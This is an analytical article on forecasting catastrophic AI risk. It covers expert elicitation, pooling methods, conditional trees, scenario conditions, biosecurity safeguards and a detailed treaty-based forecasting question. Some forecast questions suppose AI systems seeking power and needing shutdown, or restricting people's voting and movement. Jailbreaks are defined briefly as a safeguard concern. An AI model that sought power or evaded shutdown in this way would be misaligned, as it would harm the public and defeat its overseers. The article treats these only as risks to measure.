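1. The combined evidence for catastrophe comes from the cases where both experts point to it, or where one does and the other is ignorant: 0.045 × 0.06 + 0.045 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.076.
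2. The same sum for no catastrophe is 0.255 × 0.24 + 0.255 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.408.
3. The experts contradict each other in 0.045 × 0.24 + 0.255 × 0.06 = 0.026 of the total.
4. Both are ignorant in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

*Yager's rule* adds the conflict to the ignorance, which gives a final triplet of [0.076, 0.408, 0.516]. Belief in catastrophe is 7.6% and Plausibility is about 59%. *Dempster's rule* instead removes the conflict and scales up the rest, which makes little difference here.

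The combined Belief is higher than either expert's own because the method treats their evidence as independent. That assumption would be a serious mistake for a panel that has read the same briefing. If ten people each had a triplet of [0.05, 0, 0.95], their combined Belief would be 40%, and with a hundred people it would be over 99%. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling instead for experts who rely on the same evidence. In the example it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between the two experts' estimates.

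The results also depend heavily on what the experts meant by their percentages. If the experts who said 15% and 20% had no view on the remaining 85% and 80%, the combined Belief is 32%. If they were instead certain that the remainder counted against the outcome, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. An analyst who guesses which they meant can get almost any answer, so Lohn wants analysts to ask experts directly how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

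These two questions are the most useful part of the proposal. In the adversarial collaboration, for instance, the sceptics and the concerned group could have had the same Belief in catastrophe and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it. Lohn doubts this, since the concerned group cited the fate of less intelligent species as positive evidence, but nobody asked either group. The combined numbers are less useful. A government can't easily weigh the cost of a safeguard against a risk between 7.6% and 59%, and Lohn admits that the new figures are as much an attempt "to quantify the unknowable" as the old ones.

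### Other warning signs

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that XPT participants who gave high estimates for one kind of catastrophe tended to give high estimates for the others. This could be reasonable, since someone who thinks governments handle crises badly should worry more about pandemics, nuclear war and AI alike. But the same pattern would appear if some people just give higher numbers than others for anything unlikely. Organisers could separate these explanations by also asking about a few rare events with well-measured rates, such as large asteroid impacts. If a forecaster gave an impact a hundred times the rate that astronomers have calculated, readers would have reason to discount that person's figure for AI.

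The round numbers are another sign that the estimates are imprecise. LEAP's median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. The institute describes both as a roughly fivefold increase. But people who answer 1% may mean anything from about 0.75% to 1.5%, and people who answer 5% may mean anything from 3% to 7.5%, so the increase for 2050 could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

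Experts may also be too sure of themselves. Bazir reports that disagreement between LEAP's experts accounts for 51% of the variance in their forecasts, which leaves 49% for the uncertainty each expert expressed. An expert who trusted equally qualified colleagues as much as themselves would state a range about 1.4 times as wide.

People who are new to the subject have the opposite problem, because they change their estimates easily. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people gave their probability of an AI existential catastrophe before and after an event at Harvard University. The average rose by six percentage points. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it, and those who had known least about the subject changed their answers most. There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have given the answer they thought the organisers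 wanted. Still, four months of argument in the XPT changed few minds, so newcomers' answers probably depend far more on what they heard last than XPT participants' answers do.

Finally, forecasts get worse as the date gets further away. Tetlock's early research found that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a more recent analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, in which the forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But those forecasts looked only hours to years ahead, and the researchers found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas.

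AI researchers' long-range forecasts have been very unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The equivalent year for the full automation of work moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116.

### What to check in a published estimate

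1. Find the exact question, with its deadline and its threshold for harm. A headline often leaves out one of them.
2. Look up who answered, how the organisers chose them and how many dropped out.
3. See whether the same people have a record on resolved questions about AI, how far ahead they were forecasting, and whether they beat a simple rule such as extending the trend.
4. Count the rare events in that record. With fewer than about 300, it can't distinguish a forecaster who is right to say 1% from one who should say 0.1%.
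5. Check for comparison questions with known rates. Without them, nobody can tell whether a forecaster is worried about AI or just gives high numbers.
6. Look at the spread of answers and the share of zeros as well as the median. If the report gives a ratio between two medians, ask how much of it could come from rounding.
7. Compare earlier rounds, using only people who answered both times. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the current figure will move that way again.
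8. Read the forecasters' reasons for evidence on both sides. A low number from someone who has found strong evidence of safety deserves more trust than the same number from someone who has never looked.

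## Making a forecast depend on a condition

A condition has to be clear enough that all the forecasters picture roughly the same world. "If governments regulate AI well" is too vague, because some forecasters would count only worlds in which the rules had worked. Researchers have looked for better conditions by interviewing experts about warning signs, describing scenarios for AI progress, and naming specific test results and safeguards.

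### Conditional trees

In a project that began in May 2022, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each to learn what would change their minds. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Then they usually asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot, starting with events by about 2030 and then later ones. A branching diagram of such events, with a probability on each branch, is called a *conditional tree*.

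The team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and later about 20 minutes on each of a much smaller set. They gave the probability of each event and of extinction if it happened. The probability of extinction if it didn't happen follows from the law of total probability.

To compare the questions, the team measured each one's *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about extinction from the answer. Let A be the event and C extinction. Then

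VOI = P(A) × D(P(C|A), P(C)) + P(not A) × D(P(C|not A), P(C))

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)). D is the expected improvement in the logarithmic score for someone who now believes p and reports it instead of their old forecast q. The most anyone could learn is the answer to the extinction question itself, which is worth −q ln q − (1−q) ln(1−q). Dividing the VOI by this maximum gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the question is expected to remove.

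One superforecaster put the overall risk of extinction at 0.1%, and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would stop large numbers of people in some country from voting, moving freely or using their money. The forecaster said this would raise the risk of extinction to 10%.

1. The risk without the event is (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%.
2. If the event happens, D is 0.367. Multiplied by its probability of 0.005, this contributes 0.00183.
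3. If it doesn't happen, D is only 0.00015, and multiplying by 0.995 leaves it almost unchanged.
4. The VOI is therefore about 0.00198. The maximum for someone at 0.1% is 0.00791, so the question removes about 25% of this person's uncertainty.

The table gives the superforecasters' average answers for five questions. The last is a popular question from forecasting platforms.

| Event | Chance of event | Extinction risk multiplied by | Uncertainty removed |
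|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response fails to reduce the danger | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
| AI systems restrict many people's voting, money or movement by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
| Experts say by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap and practical to make | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% |
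| AI passes a particular Turing test before 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.3% |

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, theirs were on average eleven times as informative, but this difference from the platform questions was not statistically significant.

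The ninefold result depends heavily on a few answers. The answer from the superforecaster in the worked example accounts for most of the 3.6% average in the second row. Among the other seven, that question removed only about 0.5% of the uncertainty, and on average they would not have raised their forecast of extinction. Without that superforecaster's answer, the ratio would fall from nine to about six.

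The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The team had picked most of them because they looked promising in the quick first round, whereas it picked the platform questions for their popularity, and people often follow a question for its own sake. The quick round was not a very good filter, since it had eliminated the question that later scored highest. All eight raters were sceptics, with an average extinction forecast of 0.25%. It's still quite plausible that asking experts for warning signs produces better ones than choosing popular questions does. But although the average 2030 question from the interviews was nine times as informative as its platform counterpart, it removed only about 1.2% of a forecaster's uncertainty.

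The figures within a row, like other group averages, can't be combined. If they could, an event with a 16% chance that multiplied the risk by 13 would alone account for about twice the overall risk, which is impossible.

A separate group of 11 concerned experts rated some of the same questions. The question they found most informative was whether, by 2070, there would be no AI system that was both highly capable and *aligned*, meaning that it does what its developers intend. It removed 14.7% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.4% for the superforecasters. On average, the superforecasters lowered their forecast of extinction if no such system existed by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this as a sign that nobody had built a highly capable system at all. The condition could be met in a world with dangerous AI or in a world with no advanced AI, and the two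 groups probably had different worlds in mind.

Value of information depends on how likely an event is, so it works well for choosing warning signs but poorly for choosing policies. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. A forecaster who gave the treaty a 50% chance would reduce their uncertainty about extinction by about 1% if they learned whether governments had signed it. If they gave it a 1% chance, the reduction would be only about 0.03%, although the treaty would be just as effective. The low score of 0.13% for one of the platform questions, about restrictions on computing power, therefore doesn't mean the forecasters thought such restrictions would be useless.

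### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, used broader conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares the experts' median forecasts under each scenario with their forecasts when no scenario was given.

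| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Implied chance of rapid progress, if there were only two scenarios | 24% | 25% | 37.5% |

The fivefold increase that the institute reports in its headline holds for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is about twelvefold. One plausible reason is that the scenarios don't extend past 2030. A world with slow progress until then could still have very powerful AI by 2050, so the two scenarios become more similar over time.

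The last row is a test of coherence. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, the law of total probability would put the chance of rapid progress at

(overall − slow) / (rapid − slow)

For 2050 this is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25%. The result for 2030 is almost the same, but for 2100 it is 37.5%. All three should match, because the chance of rapid progress by 2030 can't depend on the date of the catastrophe. Rounding could account for the difference. If the experts' 2% for 2050 stands for anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, the chance of rapid progress implied by the 2050 forecasts ranges from 12.5% to 37.5%.

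The 2050 figures allow at most a 25% chance of rapid progress, as long as every other scenario is at least as risky as the slow one. They don't show that LEAP's experts give rapid progress a 25% chance, because the calculation leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario. Suppose the risk by 2050 is 2% under moderate progress. An overall risk of 2% would then fit a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, but it would fit equally well if moderate progress were certain, or if the chances were 30% slow, 60% moderate and 10% rapid.

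Medians make the inference weaker still. Here are three imaginary forecasters who all give rapid progress a 10% chance and slow progress 90%.

| Forecaster | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Second | 0.5% | 2% | 0.65% |
| Third | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 2.0% |

Their medians match LEAP's for 2050 and imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, but none of them believes the chance is 25%. LEAP's experts gave a similar figure, 23%, for rapid progress in 2025, but they were forecasting the panel's votes, so the similarity doesn't support the 25% figure.

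The Forecasting Research Institute may already have the data for a much better check. In LEAP's eighth wave, a few weeks earlier, it asked the panel when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive. For each person who answered both waves, it could check whether their chance of rapid progress is consistent with their risk forecasts, and publish the median result.

The scenarios have other weaknesses as conditions. Bouchard complained in 2025 that even LEAP's slow scenario described something close to human-level AI by 2030. A forecaster who expects much less progress than that has to decide whether their expectation counts as slow. The condition and the first outcome also share a deadline. If an AI disaster killed a billion people in 2028, it would probably disrupt AI development too, which could put the world in the slow scenario.

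A condition about later years can also change forecasts for earlier ones, as the panel's cybercrime forecasts show. The median expert expected Americans to report losses of $25 billion to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Progress in 2029 can't cause fraud in 2026, but forecasters who assume rapid progress by 2030 also assume that AI is already improving quickly, so they forecast higher losses for 2026. For 2031, the two forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. The FBI publishes these losses, so researchers will be able to score the forecasts, but only for whichever scenario comes true.

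### Capabilities and safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) used much narrower conditions. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The estimates covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Both groups then estimated the risk again under 13 scenarios for what AI models could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study gives these medians for the experts.

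| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, in early 2026 | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards below | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. The other was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. Together, the safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk.

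This comparison is more useful to a policymaker than LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios. The last two rows assume the same ability to make a virus, so a difference in AI progress doesn't explain the gap. A government could also require these safeguards. By contrast, experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study had to fill in much of the detail of the "pragmatic mitigations" themselves.

The virology condition came true almost immediately. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the top virologists in April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. This does not establish that the experts' estimate of the risk was now 1.5%.

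A later survey suggests otherwise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about outbreaks in 2028. o3 had already passed the virology threshold when the survey was run. The outcome was slightly broader, as it also counted $1 trillion in damage, but the median forecast was again 0.3%.

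The difference between 1.5% and 0.3% may be partly due to the change of panel. But the first panel may also have imagined a more dangerous world than the one that came about. People who thought AI was years away from passing the virology test would have associated a pass in early 2026 with enormous progress in AI generally. If the test was just easier for AI than they thought, passing it was a much weaker sign of danger.

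Parry and colleagues studied a randomised trial that tested AI's practical help more directly. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models. Forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters' predictions were the closest, at 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%.

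After learning the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered the outbreak question again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered hypothetical repeats of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without them, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

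The first survey had also asked participants how different trial results would change their forecasts. Surveying them again once the result is known can therefore show whether they correctly predicted those changes. This only partly tests conditional forecasts, because people could update exactly as they predicted and still be wrong about the outbreak.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses several levels of ability instead of a single test result. It defines each level by the hardest task a model can solve on a set of tests. For each level, experts consider what else such a model could probably do, then estimate each part of a risk scenario. Asking participants to do the same might have helped with the virology condition, since they would at least have had to consider how well a test score predicts a model's wider abilities.

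### Designing the condition

The branches should be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Otherwise, nobody can check the conditional forecasts against the overall risk. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) described possible worlds in 2025 by whether tension between the US and China rose or fell and whether the AI industry boomed or declined. It left out the combination of falling tension and a declining industry because experts thought it unlikely. That is sensible in a planning exercise, but a forecaster who gave the missing world a 5% chance could not record that probability. An "anything else" branch solves this problem. In a follow-up to the conditional trees, superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no events, and the form made their probabilities add up to 100%. It also showed each person the overall extinction risk their answers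 implied, so they could see whether they believed it.

The condition should have an early deadline and the outcome a later one. The virology study, for example, used a test result in early 2026 and an epidemic in 2028. The gap gives the condition time to have an effect and reduces the chance that the outcome determines whether the condition is met. It also lets researchers ask people again once they know whether the condition was met. However, early events may reveal less. In the conditional trees study, the concerned experts' questions about 2050 to 2070 removed 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.6% for questions about 2030.

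Each person should get only a few conditions. The superforecasters' main survey took over four hours at 20 minutes a question, and even they often gave incoherent answers at first. The experts had less time, so McCaslin and colleagues gave each of them three or six questions chosen at random. As a result, only four to six experts answered each question, and the group differed from one question to the next. For a busy panel, giving everyone the same two or three well-chosen conditions would be better than dividing a dozen among them.

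The same forecasters should estimate the risk both with and without the treaty. Suppose a panel has ten worried members, who put the risk at 20% without a treaty and 10% with one, and ten sceptics, who say 0.2% and 0.1%. Everyone agrees that the treaty halves the risk. Suppose the organisers then randomly assign ten people to forecast with the treaty and the other ten to forecast without it. If seven of the worried members land in the treaty group, its mean is 7.0% and the other group's is 6.1%, so the treaty appears to increase the risk. Seven or more would land there about one time in eleven. Asking everyone both questions avoids this problem, though some people may give different answers just because they think they are supposed to. Organisers can at least vary which question comes first.

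The question should also specify which number the forecaster should give. "How would a treaty affect the risk?" could mean the new risk, the change in percentage points or the percentage reduction. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated how AI would change the harm from cyberattacks, and on one question about ransoms they gave figures below the baseline without AI. The estimates recovered when the question stated the conditional quantity explicitly. People make this kind of mistake too, so a form should show the forecaster's number in a full sentence, such as "If the treaty is in force by the end of 2028, the chance of a catastrophe between 2029 and 2050 is 4%."

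## Forecasting risk under an international agreement on AI

The condition "if there were an international treaty on AI" is too loose for a forecast, because one already exists. The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024, and it doesn't limit how powerful a model anyone may train.

A voluntary declaration could also meet a loosely worded condition, such as "several governments and leading AI companies sign an international agreement on AI safety". Its signatories might promise outside testing of AI models and shared alerts about serious incidents. But if the US and China stayed out, and the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk, few forecasters would change their estimates of catastrophic risk much after learning of it.

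Some conditions are strict about what a treaty must contain but loose about who must join it. The prediction-market question *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* concerns a draft called the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). The question's author expected governments to rewrite the draft, so any treaty counts if it sets up a joint safety laboratory and a new international body, and bans large training runs outside the laboratory. At least one country must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, but that country need not have any AI developers.

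### What the condition has to specify

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race towards AI far more capable than people. The draft is detailed enough to provide the terms of a strict condition in a forecasting question.

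The first term of an agreement that forecasters need to know is which countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years. A useful forecasting question therefore has to name both countries and specify whether anyone would restrain developers elsewhere.

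The draft limits AI mainly by restricting the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models, and requires approval for any run above 10²² FLOP.

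Other proposals set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that regulation would start at 10²¹ FLOP under Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, and at 10²⁵ FLOP under a draft from the campaign group PauseAI. TAISC would let only its joint laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the condition specifies only "a cap on training", two forecasters could imagine limits that differ by a factor of ten thousand.

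A fixed limit also becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that used about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, and the condition should include that ban.

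To allow verification, countries would have to keep every AI chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in declared facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone who wanted to break the main limit quickly would need a bigger cluster, which is harder to hide.

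The draft also allows up to 20 short-notice inspections of suspected sites in each country every year. But the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the US and China, must approve each one by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to make up for blocked inspections. A forecaster may doubt this, so the condition should require that inspections have taken place, not just that the treaty allows them.

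Treaties often enter into force years after they are signed. The US and the Soviet Union signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. Under the draft AI treaty, countries would have 120 days after entry into force to find and register their chips. For the registers to be complete by the end of 2029, the treaty would have to enter into force by the start of September that year.

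A treaty that collapsed after a year would do little good, but it is better for the condition to specify the treaty's status on one early date, and let forecasters allow for a later collapse, than to require the treaty to last. An AI disaster in 2040 would probably end the treaty, so a condition that required it to survive until 2050 would exclude many of the futures in which it failed to prevent a catastrophe, and the forecast risk would be too low. The draft has no end date, but a country can leave with 12 months' notice if it gives up its large chip clusters.

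### A full question pair

The condition below uses the terms of the draft. It holds if all four statements are true on 31 December 2029:

1. The same agreement binds the United States and China, and neither has given notice of withdrawal.
2. The agreement bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. It may allow exceptions for specific uses, such as medicine.
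3. The agreement bans research that would greatly reduce the computation needed to train advanced AI.
4. Both countries have handed over registers of their AI chip clusters above 16 H100 equivalents, and inspectors from each country have entered declared facilities in the other.

Forecasters then answer two questions:

- If the condition holds, what is the probability that between 1 January 2030 and 31 December 2050 AI causes an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years?
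- If the condition does not hold, what is the probability of the same event in the same period?

AI counts as the cause if the deaths would not have happened without an AI system's actions or assistance. The organisers name three arms-control specialists, along with substitutes, in advance. The specialists decide in early 2030 whether the condition held.

The second question covers every world without this exact treaty, including one where the US and China agree on a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. If forecasters consider such weaker agreements likely, the gap between the two answers will understate the difference between a strict treaty and none. The organisers can fix this by adding a third branch for any other binding US–China agreement that limits AI training. This branch would also cover treaties that differ only slightly from the specified one, which matters because negotiators rarely keep every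 number in a draft.

Forecasters should also estimate the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The draft treaty lets countries use military force, as a last resort, to destroy AI hardware that someone is using to build superintelligence. If an attack on a data centre led to a nuclear war, the deaths might not count as an AI catastrophe, and the treaty would look like a success even though it had replaced one danger with another.

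The date also matters because the draft would leave existing models in use. When Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, they thought a ban on large training runs would be enough if it began immediately. They note that if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also need to control how people used it. A forecaster who expects such a model by 2029 should therefore expect the same treaty to reduce risk less than a forecaster who doesn't expect one until 2040.

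### Audits instead of a fixed limit

Scholefield and colleagues propose a *Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which would allow development above a computing threshold set by national AI safety institutes. The institutes would audit each model during training, and if they found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause.

| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Imagined voluntary declaration |
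|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | US and China lead, others join | Must include the US and China | Several countries, without the US or China |
| Limit on AI | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A pause if institutes find unacceptable risk | None |
| Checks | Chip registers, inspectors on site, limits on research | Audits of models and developers, tracking of chips, inspections | Voluntary outside testing |
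| Meets the condition above | Yes, if in force and inspected | No | No |

The conditional treaty needs its own question, because it could be in force for ten years without ever leading to a pause. Its effect would depend on whether the institutes recognised a dangerous model in time. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests of AI models are immature, and quote the UK's institute as saying that such tests can't certify a system as safe. The institutes would also need to trust each other's results. China had no official national institute when the paper appeared, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

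A condition for this treaty should therefore specify what the institutes can do. It could require, for example, that the institutes in both countries have access to models' internal workings and the legal power to stop a training run. Letting the institutes set the threshold makes the treaty more flexible but harder to forecast, because forecasters can't know in advance which models it would cover.

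### From signature to risk

"The risk under a treaty" could mean the risk after governments sign it, after it enters into force, or if everyone obeys it. Splitting the forecast into steps shows how much these risks differ. The probabilities below are illustrative and do not come from a survey. A serious breach means an unauthorised training run above the limit, or a hidden cluster large enough for one.

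| Link | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| The US and China sign the strict agreement by the end of 2028 | 5% |
| It is in force and inspected by the end of 2029, if signed | 50% |
| No serious breach up to 2050, if in force and inspected | 70% |
| Catastrophe from 2030 to 2050, if there is no serious breach | 2% |
| Catastrophe in the same period, if there is one | 8% |
| Catastrophe in the same period, if no such agreement is in force | 6% |

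The law of total probability combines them:

1. If the agreement is in force, the risk is 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 8% = 3.8%.
2. If the countries have signed it, the risk is 0.50 × 3.8% + 0.50 × 6% = 4.9%.
3. Overall, the risk is 0.05 × 4.9% + 0.95 × 6%, or about 5.9%.

A campaigner could report that the risk is two-thirds lower with the treaty, comparing 2% with 6%. An opponent could report that it is less than a fifth lower, comparing 4.9% with 6%. Both would be quoting the same forecaster accurately. The question pair above corresponds to the middle figure, 3.8%, because its condition requires a treaty in force but doesn't assume that everyone obeys it. (None of these gaps is automatically an effect of the treaty, since countries that sign one may differ in other ways.)

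The risk under full compliance is 2% rather than zero because existing models, training below the limit and work under the treaty's exceptions would still pose some danger. Under the conditional treaty, this remaining risk would depend mostly on how many dangerous models the auditors stopped in time. Suppose the 6% risk came entirely from models they would examine. Full compliance would then leave a 2% risk if they stopped two-thirds of the dangerous ones in time, and 4% if they stopped only one-third.

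It is less clear whether a breach is worse than having no treaty. A secret project would have fewer outside experts checking its safety, and its leaders would rush to finish before anyone found out. But it would probably also start later and have fewer chips than an open race. The illustrative 8% risk after a breach is based on the assumption that secrecy and haste matter more than the later start and fewer chips. With the other numbers unchanged, a treaty in force would still be associated with lower risk than no treaty unless the risk after a breach were above about 15%.

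Compliance has to last a long time. A 70% chance of going 21 years without a serious breach implies a risk of about 1.7% a year. For comparison, the US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban most of their medium-range missiles indefinitely, and the US withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI treaty would have to do better, because a single country that built superintelligence could endanger everyone.

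Forecasters should estimate the links in order, assuming each time that the earlier ones have happened. If Chinese inspectors are already working in American data centres, relations must have improved greatly, and a serious breach is less likely than it would seem today. Someone who answers the compliance question based on today's politics will be too pessimistic.

We may never know whether every party complied with a treaty, because a successful secret breach would go undetected. Organisers can score forecasts of whether a treaty will be signed, whether it will enter into force and whether any breach will be detected, and treat the rest as judgements that can't be scored.

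### The chance of an agreement

Forecasts exist for the first link, though mostly for weaker agreements. The best-known are from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), where forecasters in July 2025 gave a 19% chance of such a treaty before 2030, 30% before 2035 and 40% before 2040. These figures are more than a year old, so the current ones are worth checking.

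The forecasts imply that the chance of a treaty is about 4.6% a year up to 2030 and about 3% a year after that. Forecasters apparently did not expect a treaty to become more likely as AI grew more powerful, which is a little surprising.

The treaty only has to control or monitor AI development. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their full agreement in which the US and China first tell each other about major training runs and set limits only later. A treaty with only the first step could count as monitoring, although it would restrict nothing. The question's title also refers to being "party to" a treaty, while the text below it is about whether both countries will have signed one, and a country can sign a treaty without ratifying it.

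The 19% is still useful as an upper limit, because a strict agreement would also be a treaty that controls AI development, and so can't be more likely than the broader event. Someone who accepted the Metaculus forecast and thought that one in four such treaties would have strict terms would get about 5%, the illustrative figure used above. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

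A weaker form of international cooperation is more likely. In July 2026, the 86 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* gave a 35% chance that such an organisation would be set up before 2029 with at least three G7 members. Neither the US nor China would have to join, and the organisation wouldn't need any power over developers. The main reasons on the page include US opposition, which would make such a body less likely, and AI-related disasters, which could force governments to cooperate.

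### Forecasts of what policies would change

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop on which policies would most reduce the risk from AI. The institute, a nonprofit, had just called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. About 20 people took part, a mix of Metaculus' professional forecasters and experts on AI and policy. They began with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI became powerful and how far companies and countries cooperated. They then looked for events that would make each scenario more likely and for policies that could affect those events.

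Forecasters estimated the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, with and without controls on computer hardware. The median estimate was 68% without the controls and 51% with them. An organisation counted as being at the forefront if it had done a training run at least a tenth as large as the one that produced the first transformative AI.

That halves the odds, a substantial difference. But only five or six people answered the typical workshop question, so one or two unusual answers could account for much of the gap. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". The number of leading developers is also a poor proxy for the risk of catastrophe. Having fewer might weaken the race and make a treaty easier to enforce, but it would also concentrate power.

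The workshop also produced a detailed treaty scenario in which terrorists use an AI model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal creates support for a pause. The US then leads negotiations for a treaty that bans training runs above roughly 10²⁸ FLOP. China resists at first but joins to keep its access to AI chips.

The story's treaty would allow training runs ten thousand times larger than Scher and colleagues' draft would. The story also assumes that China is at least five years behind the US. Two years later, Scher and colleagues put the gap at about six months. With a gap that small, China would have less reason to accept American terms, and the US would take a bigger risk by stopping first. A forecast based on the 2023 story would therefore be of little use in assessing a treaty signed in 2028.

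Few forecasters have published estimates of the risk of catastrophe under a specific treaty. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) would suit such a forecast, because it has a written text and its proposer, Tolga Bilge, is an experienced forecaster. Bilge was one of the 11 people behind Samotsvety's 25% estimate for an AI takeover, but that estimate was not conditional on a treaty.

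LEAP's forecasts for slow AI progress are the closest a large panel has come to forecasting risk under a treaty, but they also cover worlds where the technology stalled without one. The unconditional forecasts don't assume that there will be no treaty. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panellists expected warning events to lead governments to impose protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

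### The nuclear parallel

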